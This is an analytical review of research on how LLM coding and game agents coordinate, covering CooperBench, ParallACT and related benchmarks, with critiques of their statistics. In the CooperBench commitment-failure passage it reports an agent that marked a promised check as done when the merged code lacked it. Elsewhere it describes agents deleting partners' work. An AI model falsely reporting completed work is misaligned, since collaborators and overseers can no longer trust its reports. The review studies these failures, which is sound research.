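Household agents had shown similar weaknesses a year earlier. Guo and colleagues sorted the unhelpful messages of GPT-4 and older models into six types but didn't count how often each occurred.

Some messages were redundant. An agent might tell a partner something that another agent had already said, or two agents might each send a third to look for the same wine in the bathroom. Other messages conflicted. One agent received orders to search the bathroom cabinet and the kitchen at the same time, and another promised each of two partners that it would search a different room. Some agents passed their own job to another agent, and some ignored questions. When asked whether it had found anything in the living room, one agent replied that it hadn't explored the bathroom yet.

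All of these except the ignored question are about who is doing what. The agents also gave orders much more often than they asked for information. In a mixed team of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents with no leader, more than half of the messages gave orders, corrected somebody or asked for help, while fewer than 10% asked for new information or a plan. GPT-4 labeled the messages, and its labels matched human labels about 92% of the time on a small sample.

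### Training agents to keep track

Another approach is to train the agents to keep better track of the world and of each other. Chen, Liu and Amato did this in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), using pairs of agents running a small model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They tested the agents on two Minecraft tasks, each lasting four turns. In the first, the agents gather resources on a small map, seeing only two squares in any direction. One agent can harvest only wood and the other only stone and iron, so each may find resources that only its partner can collect. In the second, they build a bridge from opposite sides of a gap and have to find out which pillars are safe to build on.

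The starting point is actor-critic training. An actor chooses what to do, and a critic estimates how well the team will do from its current position. The method then compares what happened with that estimate:

A = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward for the turn, V is the critic's estimate and γ discounts later rewards. If A is positive, the turn went better than expected, and training makes the actions that led to it more likely. The critic draws on both agents' information, but it is used only in training.

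Chen and colleagues add a small network to each agent. It reads a structured record of what that agent has seen and what messages it has received, and carries a summary from one turn to the next. During training the network also has to make two predictions. On the gathering task, it predicts which squares hold resources that its agent can harvest, and whether the partner will gather, move, communicate or do nothing. The software then checks both predictions against what was really on the map and what the partner really did. The combined error is

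L = λ_b L_b + λ_p L_p

where L_b is the error about the task, L_p is the error about the partner's action, and the two λs set how much each counts. In play, the agents see none of the hidden answers and rely only on their own observations and messages.

| Training | Resource gathering | Bridge building |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Actor-critic for both agents | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| With predictions of the partner's actions | 83.7% | 89.3% |
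| With predictions about the task | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| With both predictions | 92.8% | 94.4% |

Predicting the locations of useful things helped more with gathering, and predicting the partner's actions helped more with the bridge, as one would expect if agents need to track holdings and activity separately. However, the standard deviations over five training runs were about 4 to 14 points, and there were only seven test maps for gathering and three for the bridge. The comparison also leaves out a version with the new network but neither prediction, so some of the gain may come from giving the agents a tidier record of what they have seen and heard.

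Since the trained agents receive no hidden information during play, the improvement must come from better use of what they see and from what they choose to tell each other. So a team can have trouble tracking who has what even if its communication channel is adequate. The result may not carry over to free conversation, because at most two agents took part, and they exchanged facts in fixed fields.

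### Newer models and other worlds

More recent models still do poorly at this kind of work, even with some help that MineCollab doesn't provide. In Tessera and colleagues' survival game, an agent can see its teammates' health, their specialities and the resources they have requested, and a request can stay visible for ten turns. On the hardest setting, the 13 tested models averaged about 6% of the available reward.

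Agents can trade often and still coordinate badly. GPT-5.4 made more trades than any other model, 48.9 compared with 29.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and earned the second-highest reward for ordinary tasks. But it collected only 4.2% of the coordination reward on the hardest setting, about a quarter of Gemini's share. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, did much better when it had information about what needed a partner. It earned 0.7% of the coordination reward with only the rules of the basic game, and 8.8% when it also had the rules for joint tasks and cues about which targets required them.

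Shu and colleagues also gave their agents separate inventories and skills, and traced which actions contributed to finishing a task. In the best model's teams, less than a third of actions did. This shows how much of a team's effort can be wasted, but the figure doesn't separate bad communication from bad play.

In other recent benchmarks, losing track of a partner does more harm. In *MASBench* (2026), agents can carry only one type of resource at a time and earn nothing for delivering more than the target, so if two agents both fetch wood, one of the trips may be wasted. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) adds time pressure to tasks that need agents with different abilities.

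Agents also struggle when there is no hidden recipe and they only have to agree on what to build. In *Minecraftにおける大規模言語モデルエージェントの共同作業の実現可能性の調査*, a feasibility study in Japanese, Hirota and Higashinaka had agents build a garden together while discussing it. The gardens were reasonably good. The agents offered plenty of opinions but responded too little to each other's to reach agreement.

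## Who is doing what: two agents editing the same code

Code is an easier setting than Minecraft for studying who is doing what, because it has no supplies that run out, like the milk. Two agents can each have a full copy of the program, so problems come only from the changes they make. Standard software can combine those changes, and tests can check the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses both to measure how well two agents can work on one program at the same time.

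### Two features that touch the same lines

CooperBench has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from identical copies of a library. Each agent has to add one feature and sees only that feature's description. Eight of the researchers wrote the features, starting from real changes that people had contributed, and grouped them into 34 pools. Any two features from the same pool make a task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks.

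The features in a pool are compatible. For each pool, the researchers wrote one version of the code that contains every feature and passes every test. But in 77.3% of tasks, their own separate solutions conflict. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files.

Each agent works in its own container, with a separate copy of the library and tools, and cannot see its partner's files. It can take up to 100 actions and message its partner at any time. The software puts each message into the partner's next prompt, as in the Minecraft tasks.

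When both agents have finished, the software merges their patches, the lists of lines that each agent added and removed, using git, the standard program for tracking and combining versions of code. Git reports a merge conflict when both patches change the same stretch of lines and it cannot determine which version to keep. The software then tries keeping both sides' lines, and if that fails, a small language model resolves trivial conflicts. The team succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features, but the agents may divide the work differently.

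### How much the pairs lose

In the single-agent baseline, one agent adds both features. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 652.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
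| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues write in the abstract that success is 30% lower for pairs, and in the text that it is around 50% lower. Both figures are relative to the single agent's success rate, not percentage points. The 50% is for the leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude, whose pairs they report succeed about 25% of the time. The 30% is an average over all the models, and is lower because the two Qwen models lose less. However, the published counts give an average loss of 43%, or 46% if all the tasks are pooled. For the version presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%", which the counts support.

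The gap between single agents and pairs is widest for tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordinating on easy tasks but not on hard ones. However, the gap has to close at the hard end no matter what the agents do, because difficulty is defined by how often single agents fail, which leaves few successes for a pair to lose on the hardest tasks.

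Pairs might also do worse simply because a small job is awkward to split. The conference version checks this in two ways. Even on tasks where each agent could add its own feature when working alone, pairs running the best models failed about half the time. Pairs of human developers, under the same constraints, completed nine tasks out of ten, compared with three out of ten for the agents. So people who can only send each other messages can build the features separately, and the agents fail because of something in how they work.

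### Fewer conflicts, no more successes

The agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages, which were divided about equally among plans, questions and updates. Khatua and colleagues also ran the same tasks without the messaging tool. Messages significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate.

The merging procedure explains part of this puzzle. The table shows success rates when git alone merges the patches, and after the software has also tried its two repairs.

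| Model | Git alone, no messages | Git alone, messages | With repairs, no messages | With repairs, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Average of all five | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

With git alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by nearly half. Repair, which mostly means keeping both sides' lines, raised it by 12.8 points for silent GPT-5 pairs but only 6.2 for pairs that could talk. The messages had mostly prevented clashes that a simple rule could fix afterwards. A team without that rule would still have good reason to exchange messages.

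That still leaves more than 70% of the tasks, on which the pairs failed with or without messages.

### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues argue that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to build. Merge conflicts depend on where each agent edits, so git can combine their work if one keeps to lines 10 to 40 and the other to lines 60 to 90. Passing the tests also depends on design decisions, such as what a function does when the caller leaves out a setting.

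The main case comes from Jinja, a library for filling in templates. It has a function that groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a setting called `case_sensitive`, which controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city. It had to default to `False`, so that the two spellings go in one group unless the caller chooses otherwise. Agent 2 had to add a setting called `reverse`, which puts the groups in descending order.

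Both settings belong in the function's first few lines, where it lists its inputs. Git treats a block of neighbouring changes as one unit, so two separate edits there would conflict. The agents anticipated this and exchanged ten messages, totalling over 3,000 words. They identified lines 1161 to 1230 as the shared region and agreed who would edit it first and where the second setting should go. To be safe, Agent 2 included both settings in its patch, but it reported the default for `case_sensitive` as `True`, and the pair failed.

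Khatua and colleagues point out that one sentence giving the name and default to copy would have been enough. They also write that the agents never discussed the default, but in their own account Agent 1 had mentioned that it should match a similar function elsewhere in the library, and Agent 2 stated the wrong value in a status message. Neither agent objected or asked. The agents therefore had the information they needed to notice the mistake, and the failure was partly that they didn't use it.

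The instructions may also have steered the agents towards talking about where they would edit. They tell each agent to prevent any merge conflicts by giving exact file paths and line numbers and by dividing files into sections that don't overlap. They also ask it to share its approach early, again with line ranges. They don't ask it to agree on names, defaults or behaviour, so agents that talked for 3,000 words about line numbers were following their instructions. The researchers revised this wording after each kind of failure they saw, and they report that better prompts brought only marginal gains. But a prompt that asked for the design decisions would be an easy way to test their explanation.

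### What went with fewer conflicts

Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where the first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5% of the other runs. Khatua and colleagues sorted the tasks into eight levels of difficulty, and the difference was significant in seven of them.

Agents in runs without conflicts also sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts. They were more specific too, mentioning line numbers 32.6 times per run versus 22.5, and file paths 13.1 times versus 10.0.

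These are correlations, because nobody told the pairs whether to open with a plan. A pair whose features divide easily can write a clear plan at once and would probably have avoided a conflict anyway. Sorting tasks by difficulty only partly corrects for this, because a task can be hard to program but easy to divide. GPT-5 and Claude also sent more messages than the other models and had larger reductions in conflicts, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between the models.

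Khatua and colleagues interpret the questions as a symptom of trouble, since agents that are already struggling have more to ask. But in Chu and Shen's lookup task, asking first improved the answers. The experimenters chose which agents would ask in that task, so asking couldn't be a sign of trouble. The two results don't conflict, and an agent that needs to know a default value should still ask for it.

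Avoiding conflicts is also a different thing from succeeding. A pair can trade line numbers perfectly and still fail as the Jinja pair did.

### Why fifty runs failed

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs by pairs of agents and gave each one a main cause. They attributed 42% of the failures to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication.

In an expectation failure, an agent is told what its partner is doing but acts as if it had not been told. In one run, Agent A said it would edit a file and call a function that Agent B was writing. B said where in the file its code would go. A then worked as if B's code would not exist, and the merge failed.

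In another run, a direct warning had no effect. Two agents, A and B, were adding patterns for recognising kinds of text to the same part of a library. A warned B, partly in capitals, that adding A's pattern to B's copy would cause a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. The merge kept B's version of the pattern, which lacked the curly braces that A's had around the identifier, so A's tests failed. According to *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Hao Zhu had expected models that speak English to coordinate more closely, but their fluency often hid the failures.

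In a commitment failure, an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at the start of a function, at lines 100 to 104, and later reported it as done, with a tick, but the merged code had no such check. In another run, two agents agreed that one would turn each image upright before the other cropped it. Both described this order correctly and git merged their work without conflicts, but the turning step was missing, so a test that expected an upright image got a sideways one.

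The communication failures are breakdowns in the conversation itself. One agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?", but its partner never answered, and both carried on with their own assumptions.

Only this last group, about 13 of 50 runs, consists of failures to say something. In the expectation failures, one agent sent the information but the other didn't use it, and in the commitment failures, one agent didn't do what the two had agreed on. Sending more messages would do little to prevent either kind of failure.

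The exact shares are uncertain. If the 50 runs are a random sample, the true share of communication failures could be from about 16% to 40%, which is still a minority. The categories also overlap. An agent that says it has added a check when it hasn't has broken a promise, but it has also sent its partner a false message. An honest message might have saved the run.

Silence may also be undercounted. Before assigning causes, the researchers labelled the symptoms of every failed run. They classed a failure as one of coordination only if the conversation contained explicit evidence of it, and otherwise as ordinary bad programming. A design decision that neither agent ever mentions leaves no such evidence. The researchers did allow for complete silence, as in one run where the agents sent no messages and the merged code crashed because two files each needed the other to load first.

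### Promises from a separate branch

The agents in CooperBench work on separate branches, versions of the code that develop independently until somebody merges them. Suppose that Agent A writes that it has added a function at line 50. Agent B opens line 50 in its own copy and finds nothing there. It would find nothing whether A had kept its promise or not:

P(nothing there | A kept its promise) = P(nothing there | A broke it) = 1

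Looking therefore gives B no evidence either way, so B should believe A's message as much as it did before. If an agent takes the empty line to mean that the work hasn't been done, it will do the work again, and the team will end up with two versions.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse. Developers train models to resist claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent on a separate branch has to rely on its partner's word about files it can't see. Their hypothesis would not explain the commitment failures, where the partner's claims were wrong and a more trusting agent would have been worse off.

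An agent can make its promises easier to check by sending its partner the exact lines it has written. Agent 2 in the Jinja case could then have copied the default instead of recalling it. But the message doesn't prove that the branch still contains those lines an hour later. To check that, the partner needs access to the code or a shared record of it.

### Larger teams, and the pairs that succeeded

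Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks from three of the task sets. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

As in the Minecraft kitchens, some of this drop is expected simply because there are more features that can fail, assuming that each extra agent adds one. If two features both work 68.6% of the time, and each works or fails independently, each works 83% of the time. Three would all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The real teams of three and four did 10 and 17 points worse. If instead every pair of agents had its own 31.4% chance of ruining the result, three agents would succeed 32% of the time and four only 10%, since four agents make six pairs. The real results lie between the two predictions, so extra agents probably do some harm to each other's work, but many pairs don't clash.

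The experiment is small, and two-agent success was much higher than the 28% that GPT-5 pairs achieved on the full benchmark, so these tasks were easy. The experiment also didn't test a single agent adding three or four features, so we can't tell how much of the drop in success would have occurred with a lone agent.

Pairs rarely coordinated well, but Khatua and colleagues describe three things that the successful pairs did and failed pairs mostly didn't. Some divided the roles and had both agents confirm the division, which matters because a partner can easily miss a one-sided announcement. Others divided the files or line ranges precisely enough to make a clash impossible. A third group negotiated, with one agent offering complete alternatives for the other to choose from. In the Jinja case, Agent 1 could have offered either to write the whole list of inputs itself or to leave it all to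 Agent 2. A one-word reply either way would have settled who writes the default.

No agent was told to negotiate or divide roles in these ways, so the models can do so unprompted at least sometimes. It is harder to say whether this caused the successes, for the same reason as with the early plans.

### Patches that pass alone

CooperBench can't show whether an accurate message would have been enough, because its agents wrote their own messages and often got them wrong. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) wrote the agents' messages themselves.

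Two patches can each work separately but fail in combination, even when git reports no conflict. In one example, a program reads prices from a database. One agent speeds it up by saving a copy of each price the program looks up, and changes the existing update function to delete the copy when a price changes. Meanwhile, the other agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After the merge, somebody looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100 because the new function doesn't delete the saved copy. The edits are in different places, so neither git nor an agreement about which lines each agent would edit would have revealed the problem.

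Xia and colleagues count such failures as

Δ = |F_merged \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|

where F₁ and F₂ are the tests that fail with each patch alone, and F_merged are those that fail after merging. The formula removes every test that one patch breaks without help, so what remains is due to the combination. CooperBench's success rate has no such filter, and a pair there can fail because of one agent's ordinary bug.

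In one experiment, a script changed a function in Django, a Python web framework, by renaming it, adding a required input or changing the type of result it returned. A GPT-5.5 agent, unaware of the change, then wrote code that used the function. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent first received a short message describing the change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) recovered. In a simpler version with invented functions, messages of about 130 tokens cut the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

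So an agent can make good use of a message about its partner's design decisions. But software wrote these messages from a finished change, so they were complete, true and early enough, and the partner's code did not change afterward. CooperBench's agents were describing work they hadn't finished and sometimes didn't do. Even with the ideal message, 19 of 108 runs did not recover.

Failures of this kind may be uncommon in ordinary work. Xia and colleagues also took 417 pairs of real changes to Django and had agents redo each pair separately. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference. An earlier count was much higher because the researchers had tested each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but the merged code on both tasks' tests. If one patch alone would have broken the other task's test, they wrongly attributed the failure to the merge.

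One in 834 is probably too optimistic. People had already reviewed these changes and made them fit together, and Xia and colleagues kept only pairs that git could merge, discarding about 36% of the candidates in a typical batch because they conflicted. CooperBench, by contrast, deliberately uses features that overlap. Neither benchmark measures how often agents clash in ordinary work. Agents that do clash can fail badly. On tasks labelled contradictory, Mediratta and colleagues found that patches passed their own tests 98% of the time but worked together 38% of the time.

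### Newer models

Newer models complete many more CooperBench tasks, and for one of them most of the gap between a single agent and a pair has gone. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that a single GPT-5.5 agent completed 55.5% of the tasks and a pair 50.5%. The agents in these pairs could also fetch and merge each other's branches with git, so an agent could check its partner's promises against the partner's code. When one agent led the other and they shared a task list, the pair completed 61.8%, more than the single agent.

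Even with Claude Opus 4.6, a pair of agents completed half as many tasks as a single agent (13 versus 26, from a selection of 47). Du and colleagues' system, in which agents propose working rules that software then enforces, completed 28 with the same model and the same division of work. So Opus 4.6 was evidently capable of adding the features, and better models alone don't seem to remove the problem.

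It is hard to judge how much the GPT-5.5 gap has really narrowed, because the model, the tools and perhaps the grading all changed at once. CooperBench's current instructions describe testing each agent's own patch instead of a merged one, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

Some of the tests are also flawed. Du and colleagues found that 183 of the 652 tasks depend on requirements that the descriptions omit, contradict or leave unclear. For example, one description calls a setting `compress`, but the test calls it `compression`. They had an interest in excluding these tasks, since their own system had failed most of them. But the flaws don't explain the pair's lower score. Without those tasks, the single GPT-5.5 agent scores 66.3% and the pair 59.1%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 7.

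Agents that could see each other's code failed in a new way. CooperBench (2026) reports that in the GPT-5.5 runs, 32% of pairs that shared their branches submitted identical patches. Each agent had pulled in the other's work, and both submitted the solution to the same feature, so the other feature was lost.

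## What awareness, messages and turn-taking each add

The agents in CooperBench always knew that they had a partner. When many programmers each use their own agent, the agents may not know about each other, so Mediratta and colleagues started with pairs of coding agents that were unaware of each other. They then added awareness, messages and the partner's request in stages, and compared the results with those of agents that took turns.

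Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests for changes to 11 open-source programs. Request A in each pair is a real task from an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Request B involves the same code and is something a different developer might plausibly want. Mediratta and colleagues wrote 27 of the pairs by hand and had GPT-5.6 Sol produce the other 128, which they reviewed.

### Complementary and contradictory requests

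In the 70 complementary pairs, the two changes must connect through a shared interface, meaning the names and data formats one piece of code uses to call or read another. Neither change passes the test without the other.

One of these pairs comes from Vuls, a security scanner that turns data from network devices into standard product identifiers. Request A is to recognise a FortiSwitch, a make of network switch, and output an identifier for the hardware. Request B is to choose the software identifiers according to the hardware, so B's code reads what A's code writes. When two Claude Opus 4.8 agents took one request each without knowing about each other, B's agent had no hardware identifier to read and built one itself. The two sets of edits overlapped, and keeping both would have listed the switch twice. The pair succeeded once each agent knew the other existed, even without messages.

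In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests need the same code changed in ways that a merge cannot combine. "Contradictory" is a little misleading, because both requests can be satisfied together. Mediratta and colleagues kept a pair only if a joint solution passed both sets of tests and the two separate solutions failed them when merged.

One example involves a function in Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, that checks whether a string is a valid variable name. Agent A had to make the function also reject accented letters and reserved words such as `True`. Agent B had to add an optional setting that accepts dotted names such as `foo.bar` if each part is valid. Agent A rewrote the body of the function, while agent B added the setting on top of the old body. Each version passed its own tests, but git could not merge them.

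The joint solution is short, with B's setting at the top and A's stricter rules underneath. Opus 4.8 found it when one agent had both requests and every time two agents took turns. No pair working simultaneously found it, even when each agent had the other's request word for word.

### Dividing the gap

Mediratta and colleagues told the aware agents only that another agent was working on a related requirement in the same repository (the project's collection of code). Agents that could exchange messages also had one command to send them and one to read them. Some of these agents could use the commands as they liked. Others were instructed to use them at checkpoints, by sending a plan before starting, reading their partner's plan, and comparing notes after each significant change.

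The table gives success rates for Opus 4.8 and averages for six combinations of open-weight models and the programs that run them. The costs are for Opus on contradictory pairs, relative to a single agent, with output tokens weighted more heavily because they cost more.

| Condition | Contradictory: Opus | Contradictory: open models | Complementary: Opus | Complementary: open models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
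| One agent with both requests | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% | 1.17 |
| Aware, no messages | 26% | 19% | 60% | 58% | 1.14 |
| Messages in a shared file | 20% | 24% | 63% | 66% | 1.42 |
| Checkpoints in a shared file | 22% | 27% | 71% | 64% | 1.63 |
| Checkpoints with private inboxes | 32% | 28% | 77% | 64% | 2.23 |
| Communication oracle | 56% | 48% | 83% | 71% | 2.74 |
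| Hand-off, A then B | 54% | 60% | 77% | 71% | 1.18 |

Opus ran only 50 of the contradictory pairs, so each pair is two percentage points. A single agent completed 31 and the unaware agents completed 8, a gap of 23. Agents that were merely aware completed 13. Agents with free messages in a shared file completed 10, and those with the best channel completed 16. The communication oracle completed 28, three fewer than the single agent. Its gain of 12 over the best channel is about half of the whole gap.

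Several of these differences could be due to chance. The drop from one agent to two is statistically significant, as are the communication oracle's gain over the best channel and the hand-off's gain over unaware agents. The effect of awareness and the difference between awareness and messages are not significant. The best channel beat unaware agents (p = 0.04), but Mediratta and colleagues made 18 comparisons on these tasks, and chance could easily produce one result like that. On the 35 complementary pairs that Opus ran, the only significant difference in success is the drop from one agent to two.

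The open models had more pairs to work on, and awareness made no difference to their results on contradictory pairs. Messages added four to nine points. These gains are significant when all six combinations are pooled, but pooling counts every task six times. Tested separately, at most two combinations showed a significant gain over awareness.

Messages helped these models more on complementary pairs, where free messages in a shared file recovered 13 of the 19 points lost. This is probably because agents in those pairs mainly need to learn a name or a format, which one message can supply. In a contradictory pair, they also have to settle who will rewrite the function.

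A single agent completed 62% of the tasks. Most of its failures came from getting details wrong that the tests checked, such as which function the logic belonged in, rather than from the difficulty of the tasks. When it had the tests available while it worked, it completed 98%. Unaware agents with their own tests still completed only 38%, so helping each agent do its own job better widened the gap between them and the single agent to 60 points.

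### Messages that nobody read in time

The Opus agents sent their first message before editing anything in 79% of turns on contradictory pairs and 88% on complementary pairs. But recipients read only 21% and 23% of messages, respectively, before making their first edit, and they never opened about a third of the messages.

Mediratta and colleagues conclude that the agents know what to communicate but fail to act on it in time. The agents may be less at fault than this suggests. Between 27% and 29% of messages arrived after the recipient had finished and could no longer read them. These must make up most of the third of messages that went unread, so agents that were still working left few messages unread.

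The tools made agents likely to read messages late. Agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their turns, and at the start their partner had often written nothing yet. The ordinary read command returned any messages already in the inbox without waiting for more. An agent could therefore follow the checkpoint instructions exactly, sending its plan and checking for its partner's, and still find an empty inbox and start editing. Only agents in the communication oracle had a version of the command that waited up to 90 seconds for messages.

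Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental team feature in Claude Code, the program that ran the Opus agents in ParallACT. The feature delivers messages automatically, and a message to a teammate that has stopped can start it working again. Mediratta and colleagues used their own simpler commands instead of this feature.

*AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how agents receive messages affects their accuracy. Teams of four agents answered difficult questions about how large programs behave. Agents either had to stop working to listen for messages or had a background process that listened for them and showed new messages at their next step. Background delivery raised the share of questions answered correctly from 51.6% to 62.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 39.5% to 50.8% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

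One question required logs that MinIO, a storage server, doesn't normally print. Without background delivery, one agent tried to switch the logs on, used the wrong setting name and gave up without telling anyone. Another agent had found the right name but never mentioned it. With background delivery, an agent switched the logs on and posted the results to the others. That run's answer met all 16 grading criteria, compared with 11 in the run without background delivery.

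Some of that gain came from sending more messages, since Ren and colleagues also told the agents with background delivery to post discoveries as they made them. The agents weren't allowed to edit the code, so they had no merge conflicts to avoid. Four of the seven researchers work at Coral AI Labs, and the tool is their own.

Delivering messages quickly isn't always enough. Khatua and colleagues put each message straight into the partner's next prompt, but their pairs succeeded no more often than silent ones. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) illustrates why with a simpler case. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat and the group is stuck.

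Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 27 of 30 runs without messages. When every agent sent one message before each move, and the software showed everyone all the messages, they still got stuck in 26 of 30. With three rounds of messages before each move, they got stuck in none of 20 runs. After one round, the agents may all know that they have the same plan without having settled which of them should change plans. So even if ParallACT's agents had read each other's opening messages immediately, they might have needed time to reply before they started editing.

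### Agreeing on a design and still colliding

In ParallACT, outside the communication oracle, 88% of conversations on contradictory pairs and 76% on complementary pairs dealt with the code that both agents needed. The agents reached a concrete agreement on names, formats or who would edit what in 59% of conversations on contradictory pairs and 74% on complementary pairs. A language model assigned these labels, and it matched a human on 90% of a sample of 30 conversations.

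Checkpoints made agreement more common. On contradictory pairs, agents with checkpoints agreed in 72% of conversations, compared with 46% when they could message freely. Runs with an agreement also succeeded more often, 36% against 24%. But 61% of the contradictory runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those succeeded.

Git is part of the reason. If the two Ansible agents agree on the right joint function and both write it, git still reports a conflict when one uses single quotation marks and the other uses double. Mediratta and colleagues found agents that had agreed on a correct design but whose code then conflicted over quotation marks, variable names or import order. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code. Many of these agents tried to keep their promises, unlike the agents that Khatua and colleagues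 had seen break theirs.

Across all conditions where Opus agents worked simultaneously, 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs involved two patches that each passed their own tests but failed in every combination. Nearly all of these produced a merge conflict. In 53% of the failures on complementary pairs, git merged the code without a conflict, but the halves didn't match on a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. The FortiSwitch pair would fail this way if A's code wrote `fortiswitch-108e` and B's code looked for a name beginning with `switch`.

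A better merging tool might help many of the contradictory pairs succeed. ParallACT combines patches much as CooperBench does, and the language model that resolves the leftover conflicts has only half a billion parameters. Compared with git, this method raised success on contradictory pairs from 14% to 16% for unaware Opus agents, and from 22% to 32% for agents with checkpoints and private inboxes. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that merging afterwards closes little of the gap, but they didn't try a strong model that could read both requests and both patches. Such a model would do much the same job as the second agent in a hand-off.

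### Naming an owner

Agents can avoid the quotation-mark problem by agreeing that only one of them will edit the contested code. In the communication oracle, agents assigned an owner in 85% of conversations on contradictory pairs, and the share of runs with merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds to less than one-fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one.

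The second comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only 48 conversations. The percentages amount to about 25 successes in 41 runs with an owner and 2 in 7 without. If ownership made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about one time in eight. Pairs with an easier task may also find it easier to settle on an owner. The fall in conflicts is more convincing, because two agents can't make clashing edits to a function that only one of them edits.

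Anthropic similarly recommends that teammates in its team feature each own different files, because two who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work. Dividing up files doesn't help the Ansible pair, since both requests are about one function. One agent has to write that function for both requests, so it must know what its partner needs.

### What else the communication oracle changed

Mediratta and colleagues included the communication oracle to find out whether agents lacked information about each other's tasks or used the channel badly. The oracle's success suggests that agents lacked the information, but the researchers also changed other things in that condition.

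Agents with ordinary messages received one request and an instruction to resolve it. Nobody told them that their changes would be merged with their partner's, or that the partner's request mattered to the result. In the communication oracle, agents were told that both sets of changes would be merged and that the merged result had to satisfy both requests. They were also told to communicate to solve the requests jointly, and they had the command that waits for a message. The 12 extra successes could come from any of these differences.

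A fair test would give each agent everything except its partner's request. The FortiSwitch requests are only two or three sentences each, so an agent that knew both had to work could have pasted its own request into its first message. If success then rose to nearly 56%, that would mean the agents had lacked a reason to ask and could have found out the rest for themselves.

Agents in the communication oracle divided the work differently, leaving parts of their own requests for their partners to write. When the agents were unaware of each other, A's patch passed its own tests in 68% of runs and B's in 92%. In the communication oracle, those figures fell to 56% and 70% because the patches were less complete on their own, but the combined code succeeded far more often.

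In 15% of conversations (about seven runs), one agent did everything and the other withdrew. The pair then worked like a single agent given both requests, but cost more to run.

### Taking turns

Without any messages, a hand-off achieves about as much as the communication oracle, because the second agent can build on the first one's finished code. Opus completed 27 of the 50 contradictory pairs with a hand-off, at less than half the communication oracle's cost. The open models did as well with a hand-off as with a single agent. Giving each agent a second turn raised Opus's cost by more than half but didn't significantly improve its success.

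Hasan and BusiReddyGari found a similar effect in a test based on the dining philosophers problem, where agents share forks around a table. Gemini agents got stuck in 90% of runs when they moved simultaneously, but never when they moved one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 agents, however, still got stuck in 12 of 20 runs when taking turns, because they kept choosing to wait.

A different weakness of hand-offs between coding agents is that the second agent may remove the first one's work. Overwrites made up 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs, compared with 5% on complementary pairs. In two-turn runs, the first agent's request passed its tests 37% of the time after an overwrite and 73% of the time otherwise.

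The order of the agents can therefore matter. When B's agent went first, the open models' average success on contradictory pairs fell from 60% to 46%. For one of these models, Qwen running in OpenAI's Codex, request B passed its tests 84% of the time when B's agent went second and 48% when it went first. The Ansible pair shows how this could happen, because an agent that replaces the whole body of a function can easily delete a setting the other agent has just added.

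Mediratta and colleagues found that when agents could see the edit history, which shows who changed what, overwrites rose from 15% of hand-offs to 30%. They had expected agents to preserve more of each other's work. In four-turn runs, the share in which one agent removed its partner's lines and the partner put them back rose from 15% to 39%. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the new code as part of how the program already worked and extended it. With the history, they often compared a partner's edit with their own request, judged it to be a failed attempt at the same thing and replaced it. The history also made it easy for them to restore their own earlier version.

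This mistake was easy to make because the second agent knew from its instructions that another agent had already worked in the repository, but had little reason to guess that the other agent had been working on a different request. Adding a sentence to the instructions to explain this might prevent many of the overwrites, though Mediratta and colleagues didn't try it. Opus succeeded on 50% of contradictory pairs with the history and 54% without it, so the history did little harm to its final results.

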